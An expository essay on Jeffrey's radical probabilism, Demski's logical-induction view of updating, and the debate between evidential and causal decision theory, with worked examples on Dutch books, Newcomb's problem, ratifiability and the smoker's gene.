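The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended virtual evidence in his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. According to Demski, Pearl argued that it is easier to judge when virtual evidence applies than to judge whether rigidity holds. Virtual evidence can be used to combine expert opinions without knowing what the experts saw. Suppose you think the odds are 3:1 that an artifact came from Earth and not from ancient aliens. A metallurgist's tests favor Earth by 4:1, and an anthropologist's study of the style favors aliens by 2:1. If the two judgments are independent of each other and of your earlier information, the new odds are 3 × 4 × ½ = 6, or 6:1 for Earth.

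### Betting against one's future self

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher David Lewis devised one to show that rational agents must update by conditioning. Suppose your credence in E is .5 and your credence in H given E is .8, but if you learn E you will set your credence in H to .6. A bookmaker offers you two bets:

- You pay 80 cents and receive $1 if E and H are both true, with a refund if E is false.
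- You pay 10 cents and receive 20 cents if E is true.

Both bets are fair by your present credences. If E is false, you get the refund on the first bet and lose 10 cents on the second. If E is true, you make 10 cents on the second bet, but you lose 20 cents on the first when the bookmaker buys it back for 60 cents, which is now your fair price. You again lose 10 cents overall.

The bookmaker must know what you will do if you learn E, but need not know whether E is true. If you unexpectedly moved to a probability of .9, you would sell the first bet for 90 cents and finish 20 cents ahead. Demski therefore holds that the argument applies only to an agent whose update rule the bookmaker knows in advance. If evidence need not become certain, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that a rule known in advance must be rigid.

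One constraint survives even when nobody can predict the update. Your present credence should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is:

P_now(X) = E_now[P_later(X)]

Suppose your credence in X is .6, but you think it equally likely that tomorrow it will be .3 or .7, an average of .5. For 60 cents, a bookmaker sells you a ticket that pays $1 if X is true. The bookmaker also pays you 50 cents for a promise to hand over, tomorrow, as many cents as your percentage credence in X then. Tomorrow the bookmaker buys the ticket back at your new price, and you keep your promise by paying the same sum. These payments cancel, so you have lost 10 cents. Here the bookmaker needs to know only your present credences, including those about your future opinions.

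Van Fraassen's reflection principle is stronger. It requires that, on the supposition that your later credence in X will be x, your present credence in X is also x:

P_now(X | P_later(X) = x) = x

Betting arguments support this principle too, but it has absurd consequences. Suppose you are about to take a pill that will make you 99 per cent confident that you can fly. Reflection and the weaker equation about averages would both require you to be 99 per cent confident already. A bookmaker who knew about the pill could make a sure profit by buying a ticket from you today that pays $1 if you can fly, for next to nothing, and selling it back tomorrow for 99 cents. But you are open to this loss because tomorrow's credence is irrational, and adopting it a day early would not make you more rational. Weisberg estimates informally that almost all philosophers reject reflection.

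Demski answers that a rational agent trusts the future results of its own reasoning, but not every belief it might come to hold. A pill that changes its beliefs interrupts that reasoning, so the agent doesn't have to trust the result. When a commenter asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski replied that it didn't, and that it was his view of the sensible way to interpret them. The betting arguments therefore don't settle which changes of belief an agent should trust.

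### Radical probabilism in Jeffrey's own work

Bradley describes Jeffrey's radical probabilism as the denial of two ideas: that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point, and that only learning a certainty can justify a change of belief. Jeffrey held that probabilistic judgment is basic and need not rest on anything more certain.

*Bayesianism with a Human Face* was partly a reply to the philosopher Clark Glymour, who defined a Bayesian as someone who has a complete set of precise credences and updates them by conditioning. Jeffrey wrote that he was not a Bayesian by that definition. He used the word for someone who maximizes expected utility.

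Jeffrey also thought people can do without precise credences. He represented a state of belief by a set of probability functions, all of which agree with the judgments the person has made. For example, a credence of .3 in A and .8 in B does not determine a credence in "A and B", because the laws of probability require only that it lie between .1 and .3. If the person then learns E, they condition on E each function in the set that gives E a positive probability.

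Jeffrey saw no point in inventing probabilities before they are needed. Suppose you think a hundred statements are equally probable but have no opinion about how probable, and tomorrow you will learn how many of them are true. If seventy are true, your credence in each should become .7. You can know this today without having a numerical credence in any of them.

A common worry is that such a permissive theory would accept any consistent set of opinions, however strange. Jeffrey replied that no law forbids wearing chain mail on a city bus, yet hardly anybody does. Similarly, people mostly form the opinions that seem right to them in the circumstances. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* defends him against the sharper charge that he could not consistently call probabilities subjective and also regard some judgments as better than others.

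Jeffrey's paper also addresses what Glymour called the problem of old evidence. Newton's theory of gravity gained support from explaining facts about the tides that people already knew. But conditioning on evidence E that already has probability 1 changes nothing, so it is hard to see how E could support a theory. Garber's solution was to treat the discovery that the theory implies E as the new information. Jeffrey added that Newton probably expected his theory to yield the truth about the tides before he knew all the details himself.

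For example, suppose a physicist gives a new theory a credence of .2. She is sure that it implies something definite about the tides, and she thinks that if it is false, it has a one in four chance of getting them right. Her credence that it implies the truth about the tides is therefore .2 + .8 × .25 = .4. When she calculates that it does, her credence in the theory rises to .2 / .4 = .5, although she has learned nothing new about the tides themselves.

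Such discoveries do not always support a theory. Jeffrey imagined finding that a theory of acupuncture implied the correct value for the effect of gravity on the color of light. The most likely explanation would be that the theory was inconsistent and so implied everything. With help from Lewis and two other philosophers, he proved a general condition for support that excludes such cases. Implying the truth about a subject supports a theory if you were not already sure that it implied nothing false about the subject, and if finding that it had any implications about the subject would not make you more doubtful of it.

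### Demski's version and logical induction

Demski keeps the traditional assumptions that credences change over time and that at any one time they obey the laws of probability. He drops the assumptions that only observations justify a change, that observations become certain, and that updates are rigid. He instead requires that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent.

His main reason is logical uncertainty. An agent can change its mind by thinking longer, without observing anything. For example, it might apply a rule of thumb and conclude that a large number is very probably prime. It also cannot always plan its response in advance. Someone who came across a convincing proof of a result they thought impossible might not know what to believe until they had worked through it.

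Demski finds it surprising that Jeffrey seems to have reached his view without this motive. Jeffrey's work on old evidence is a partial exception, since the physicist in the example changes her mind after a calculation. But Jeffrey and Garber represented her discovery as ordinary conditioning on the proposition that the theory implies the facts. Demski's updates need not correspond to any such proposition.

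Demski adds two requirements on credences over the long run. One is convergence, which means that credences must eventually settle down. If your credence in a statement forever swings below .4 and above .6, a bookmaker can keep buying bets on it from you when your credence is low and selling them back when it is high. Conditioning does not guarantee convergence. Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, but the coin is fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, which happens infinitely often with a fair coin, the agent's credence in each hypothesis returns to one half, and the next toss moves it to one third or two thirds.

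A defender of conditioning can reply that the agent should have considered the possibility of a fair coin. Demski answers that no agent can include every possibility, because the real world is too large to fit inside any agent's set of hypotheses.

The other requirement is calibration. If events you give a credence of .8 happen nine times out of ten, a bookmaker can buy tickets on them from you for 85 cents each and make an average of 5 cents per ticket. Demski acknowledges that this is not a Dutch book in the usual sense, because the bookmaker could lose money on any single ticket. The convergence argument has a similar weakness, since the bookmaker may be left holding a losing ticket if your credence stops swinging.

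Both requirements come from logical induction, an algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It gives a definite procedure for producing the updates, which Jeffrey never attempted. The algorithm simulates a market in mathematical and empirical statements and uses the market prices as its credences. The traders are programs with efficient betting strategies, and a theorem prover settles bets as it proves or refutes statements. At each step the algorithm finds prices at which the traders' demands balance. No efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Credences that kept swinging or stayed miscalibrated would give some trader such profits, so they must converge and become calibrated.

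Because the algorithm is a fixed procedure, a bookmaker with enough computing power could predict its updates and exploit them. The guarantee covers only efficient strategies, and it concerns long-run behavior, so it does not show that any particular update is good. A logical inductor also departs from Jeffrey's theory because its credences at any given time obey the laws of probability only approximately.

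### Conditioning on the signal

A commenter on Demski's post objected that an artificial agent can always find something certain to condition on. The agent may doubt what its camera shows, but it can be certain that its reasoning program received a particular message. It can then work out how likely that message would be if the cloth were red, allowing for bad light and faulty wiring. Conditioning on the message gives the same answer as virtual evidence with the same likelihood ratio.

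Demski replied that the agent's model would then have to contain the whole process that produced the message. The usual guarantees for conditioning also require the true state of the world, or something close to it, to be among the agent's hypotheses. The commenter accepted the point about hypotheses, but thought modeling a few extra sources of error was only a difference of degree. The commenter also argued that information must cross some boundary to enter the part of the system that does the updating. Demski liked Jeffrey's idea of doing without such a boundary, but had not seen Jeffrey explain how.

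The objection is therefore strong for sensors but weaker for conclusions that an agent reaches by thinking. A logical inductor finds its new credences by balancing the demands of its traders, and it does not start with a list of possible messages and their likelihoods. One can describe the change as conditioning on "I made this update", but only after calculating the update by other means.

In 2025 Demski extended the market picture to evidence. He suggested treating an observation as a trader with unlimited money who pushes the price of a statement to 0 or 1, and weaker evidence as a trader who pushes less hard. For example, a philosophical intuition can count for or against a theory, and stronger considerations can later outweigh it. Demski thinks AI systems will need to treat arguments this way on questions where feedback about the final answer is no more reliable than the arguments themselves.

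## Newcomb's problem, ratifiability and acts as evidence

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case in which EDT and CDT disagree. Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers' attention in 1969. You must take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

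| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. The desirabilities are then

- des(one box) = .99 × 1,000,000 + .01 × 0 = 990,000
- des(both) = .01 × 1,001,000 + .99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. Jeffrey pointed out that the predictor need not be highly accurate for this to hold. Let β be the probability that the closed box is full given that you take one box, minus the probability that it is full given that you take both. Taking one box then has a higher expected payoff by 1,000,000β − 1,000, so EDT recommends it whenever β is above .001. Even a predictor that is right 50.1 per cent of the time meets this condition, since it gives β = .002.

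Causal theorists object that the closed box already either contains the money or doesn't, and that in either case you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Taking both is bad news about the closed box, but does not change its contents. One-boxers answer that they usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers usually don't. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has arranged to reward people who take one box, and that nobody standing in front of the boxes can change what it has done.

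### Ratifiability

Jeffrey's 1965 rule recommends taking only one box. By the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* in 1983, he thought this was the wrong answer. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, recalls that Jeffrey described the problem in 1983 as a rock on which Bayesianism might founder. Jeffrey introduced ratifiability because he wanted his theory to recommend taking both boxes without using causal notions. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the assumption that one has decided on it.

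The test separates deciding on an act from performing it. You suppose you have made a decision, revise your credence about the closed box accordingly, and then compare carrying out the decision with performing the other act.

| Supposed decision | Credence that the closed box is full | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | .99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Both | .01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

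Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice. If you had decided to take just one, you would wish to switch, whereas if you had decided to take both, you would be content to go ahead.

The calculation assumes that once you have decided, your act is no further evidence about the prediction. Van Fraassen thought of a case where this fails. You and your clone are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each of you serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, but you both do better if you both stay silent. Suppose that either of you might fail to carry out your decision, and that if one of you does, the other probably will too. Even after deciding to confess, you would regard your own silence as evidence of your clone's silence. Silence would then look better, so confessing would not be ratifiable, although it is the act Jeffrey wanted his rule to recommend. Jeffrey reported the case in the 1983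 edition and later accepted that ratifiability breaks down in some cases.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gave the idea a precise form. Divide the world into states K that the agent cannot influence, and define the value of doing B, given that one has chosen A, as

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × des(B and K)

An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. But applying this test requires a causal judgment about which states the agent cannot influence, and anyone who can make that judgment could simply apply CDT. Joyce later came to a similar conclusion. He thought Jeffrey had given up on ratifiability for poor reasons, but that the sound arguments from it presuppose CDT. The table above supports his view, since each row holds the contents of the closed box fixed while the act varies.

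Ratifiability also fails to settle some choices. In Skyrms's Nice Demon case, a demon you trust completely has predicted whether you will do A or B. If it is right, you get 1 for A or 2 for B, and if it is wrong, you get nothing. Both acts are ratifiable, because switching would forfeit the reward. EDT recommends B. But if you start out 90 per cent sure that you will do A, CDT values A at .9 and B at .2. Skyrms used this case to prove that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation always makes the two theories agree by the moment of choice. In his Mean Demon case, the demon punishes you for doing what it predicted, so neither act is ratifiable.

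### Deliberation and the tickle defense

In papers from 1988 and 1993, Jeffrey recast ratifiability in terms of how an agent's probabilities change during deliberation. He still accepted that the agent in Newcomb's problem faces a decision and that taking both boxes is correct.

His online chapter gives a model of this kind. You and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn, which contains tickets marked "one" and "both" in an unknown proportion. Your ticket determines your choice, and the predictor's determines its prediction. If you first think every proportion equally likely, the probability that the closed box is full is 2/3 given that you take one box and 1/3 given that you take both. So β is 1/3, and taking one box looks far better. As you become surer of the mixture in the urn, you learn less about it from your own ticket. When you are about 99.9 per cent sure what you will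 do, β has fallen to .001, and after that taking both looks better.

Ellery Eells defended EDT in a similar way. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the idea with a "tickle", a feeling that reliably signals whether the predictor has filled the box. Someone who notices the tickle already knows whether the box is full, so their choice is no longer evidence about it and EDT agrees with CDT. Eells argued that rational agents always know their own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge plays the same role as the tickle. Whatever makes them predictable must affect their choice through those beliefs and desires, so an agent who knows them learns nothing more about the box from the act.

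Skyrms found a gap in this defense. An undecided agent who follows EDT prefers one box, so it grows more confident that it will take one. β shrinks as this confidence grows, and deliberation stops when β reaches .001, where the two acts are equally desirable. In the urn model, the agent is then about 99.9 per cent sure of taking one box. Huttegger changes one assumption about how deliberation proceeds and finds that EDT and CDT agree more widely than Skyrms's result suggested. In his models, they conflict only when agents expect not to be fully effective in what they do.

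### The smoker's gene

Jeffrey's last position rests on a more realistic example. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might incline people to smoke and also, separately, cause lung cancer. On this hypothesis smoking itself is harmless. Jeffrey gave a smoker who believes it these probabilities:

| | Bad version of the gene | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that you have it | .3 | .7 |
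| Probability of smoking, given the gene | .9 | .5 |
| Probability of cancer, given the gene | .2 | .01 |

The probability that you will smoke is .3 × .9 + .7 × .5 = .62, and the probability that you will smoke and get cancer is .3 × .9 × .2 + .7 × .5 × .01 = .0575. Your probability of cancer given that you smoke is therefore .0575 / .62, or about .093. The same calculation for quitting gives .025. With illustrative payoffs of 5 for smoking and −100 for cancer, smoking has a desirability of 5 − 9.3 = −4.3 and quitting has −2.5, so quitting is more desirable by about 1.8.

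Now suppose you take a test that shows which version you have. With the bad one, your probability of cancer is .2 whatever you do, so smoking scores −15 and quitting −20. With the good one, smoking scores 4 and quitting −1. Smoking scores 5 more in both cases, and you can work this out before you take the test.

Fisher's smoking story seems to clearly support CDT. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes judging a decision theory by what would happen if a whole population had to follow it. If everyone in the story were made to quit, their genes and cancer rates would stay the same, and each smoker would lose something worth 5.

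Jeffrey agreed that continuing to smoke is preferable, but he came to doubt that the smoker has a decision to make. He thought of an option as something whose probability you can bring close to 1. You cannot do that if your gene fixes your chance of smoking at .9 or .5. You may find that you have quit, but quitting was not simply up to you. He described such a smoker as trying to discover how their mind is already made up.

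Jeffrey raised a further difficulty with Newcomb's problem. In an ordinary decision, the probabilities of outcomes given acts stay fixed as you deliberate, while the probabilities of acts given outcomes change. Newcomb's problem seems to fix both. Suppose the closed box is 99 per cent likely to be empty given that you take both boxes and 1 per cent likely given that you take one. If you are also 99 per cent likely to take both given that it is empty, the laws of probability make your chance of taking both exactly one half, and deliberation cannot change it. Jeffrey compared such problems to Escher's endless staircase, in which each step makes sense but the whole does not. He kept to this view in his last book, published in 2004.

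The difficulty disappears if the story gives only the predictor's accuracy for each choice, as the version at the start of this section does. Jeffrey also admitted that anyone can surely reach out and take one box or two. Joyce developed this point, arguing that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are so closely tied to what makes her do it that her decision gives her evidence strong enough to outweigh any earlier correlation. She can therefore regard her choice as free even when a predictor has a good record, and Newcomb's problem remains a counterexample to EDT. Joyce's reply is convincing for Newcomb's problem but less so for a smoker with a strong craving, whose decision to quit may be poor evidence that they will.

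### Demski on whether CDT and EDT agree

Demski reached ratifiability while trying to repair CDT rather than EDT. Suppose a forgetful football fan can never remember their favorite team but picks the right team's merchandise 95 per cent of the time when buying on impulse. There are mugs for four teams, and the right mug is worth 10 and a wrong one −10. EDT values buying a mug at .95 × 10 − .05 × 10 = 9. CDT ignores what the choice would reveal, so it gives each mug a one in four chance of being right and a value of −5, and the fan buys nothing. Demski concluded that EDT confuses evidence with influence and that CDT fails to use the evidence.

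He proposed that the chosen act must be the best one by CDT's standards after the agent has conditioned on having chosen it. If the fan has picked a mug, it is probably the right one, so switching would be a mistake. The rule therefore permits buying a mug, but it also permits buying nothing, since someone who has picked no mug has learned nothing about their favorite team. Demski first suggested choosing the permitted act with the highest expected value, but he noticed that an act can score well only because choosing it avoids revealing bad news about the agent.

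He then realized that his rule was Jeffrey's ratifiability, and saw that defenders of EDT could use it too. Suppose an EDT agent knows its own policy and departs from it only when a randomizer, with small probability, picks another act, so that every act remains possible. Because the agent already knows its policy, its act is evidence only of what the randomizer did. If the predictor cannot foresee the randomizer, the act is no evidence about what is in the closed box, and EDT takes both boxes. For the same reason, the agent defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself whose randomizer is independent. Demski called this a very strong version of the tickle defense.

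EDT and CDT still disagree when the predictor can also foresee the randomizer's output. An EDT agent then takes one box and a CDT agent takes both. Another such case is Death in Damascus, where Death waits in whichever city he has predicted the agent will be in. Whichever city the agent expects to choose, CDT favors the other, so a CDT agent can settle only on a coin toss between staying and fleeing. An EDT agent sees no point in fleeing, because Death knows how the coin will land.

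To close this gap, Demski suggested a "Law of Logical Causality", under which an agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if conditioning on the event changes the probability the agent gives to that act. A perfect predictor's prediction counts as an effect, so CDT takes one box. The smoker's gene does not count as an effect if the smoker already knows their own decision, because learning about the gene would not change what they expect to do. Demski said the proposal was far from watertight and badly needed formalizing. A commenter described a problem in which an agent following the law would treat itself as controlling whether its own logic is consistent. Demski agreed that this seems to get the agent into trouble, and suspected that the law does not apply there.

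### Betting against CDT

Demski also devised a Dutch book against CDT for cases where CDT's value for an act differs from the act's desirability. The agent prices a bet one way before choosing and another way as part of the choice. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the closed box is full, and its price is refunded if you take both boxes. Beforehand you would pay 99 cents for it, because your credence in a full box given that you take one box is 0.99. But if you are still undecided when you compare your options, your credence in a full box is one half, and under CDT taking one box cannot change it. Taking one box and selling the ticket for 60 cents then looks better than taking one box and keeping it. You lose 39 cents if you take one box and sell, and you break even if you take both boxes. As long as you have some chance of taking one box, a small side bet on your choice turns this into a sure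 loss.

A causal theorist can answer that the agent should reprice the ticket once it knows what it has decided. If it has decided to take one box, it would be 99 per cent confident that the box is full and would refuse to sell the ticket for 60 cents. The argument therefore works best against versions of CDT without a ratifiability requirement.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), offers his own Dutch book against CDT. You can press a button or not. Pressing costs $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would press, and earns $1 if it foresaw that you wouldn't. Afterwards you can bet that the prediction was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If you press and then bet, you lose 50 cents whatever the prediction was. Ahmed argues that CDT will lead an agent who thinks the predictor probably foresaw a press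 to do both.

In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz replies that such an agent should not keep its initial credence. As it becomes inclined not to press the button, it should come to think that the predictor foresaw this. Deciding not to press and then betting is stable and earns 50 cents, so a version of CDT that picks the best stable decision avoids the loss. Schwarz concedes that a version allowing any stable decision may not avoid it.

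### Policies, predictions and distant reasoners

Advocates of the decision theories developed around MIRI reject EDT even though they agree with it about Newcomb's problem. In timeless decision theory, as *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes it, an agent considers what would follow if its decision computation had a different output. The prediction depends on that output but Fisher's gene does not, so the agent can take one box and keep smoking. In updateless decision theory, the agent chooses a whole policy before observing anything, and in functional decision theory, it considers which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. Advocates of these theories object to EDT's behavior when both boxes are transparent, a case in which, as Schwarz notes, an EDT agent takes both. Once the agent sees the million, its choice gives it no evidence about the money, so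 it has no reason to leave the other $1,000. But a good predictor will foresee this and leave the million out, whereas it would put the million in for an agent whose policy was to take one box.

Ahmed's best-known case for EDT is a bet about the past. You must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past has caused you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is $9 better either way and you can't change the past, so CDT takes it. But if you take Bet 1, the proposition is false and you are certain to lose. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who study AI and decision theory, recommended Ahmed's work and restated his version of the tickle defense. They noted that a hidden cause might affect an agent's decision algorithm as well as its beliefs and desires. Knowing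 your beliefs and desires would not protect you from a gene that changed how you reason about decisions. Ahmed's book does not discuss updateless reasoning.

Oesterheld has also argued that EDT gives agents a reason to cooperate with others they will never meet. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason much as you do but want different things. Your decision to help them is evidence that they will decide to help you. Suppose helping lowers your utility by 1 and their help raises it by 3. EDT then recommends helping if doing so raises your probability that they help by more than one third. CDT gives you no reason to help, because you cannot affect them. To apply the argument, you need some idea of what distant agents want, and the correlation may be weak. Demski's result also suggests that an agent that already knows its own policy may learn nothing about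 the others from following it.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after telling each how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent.
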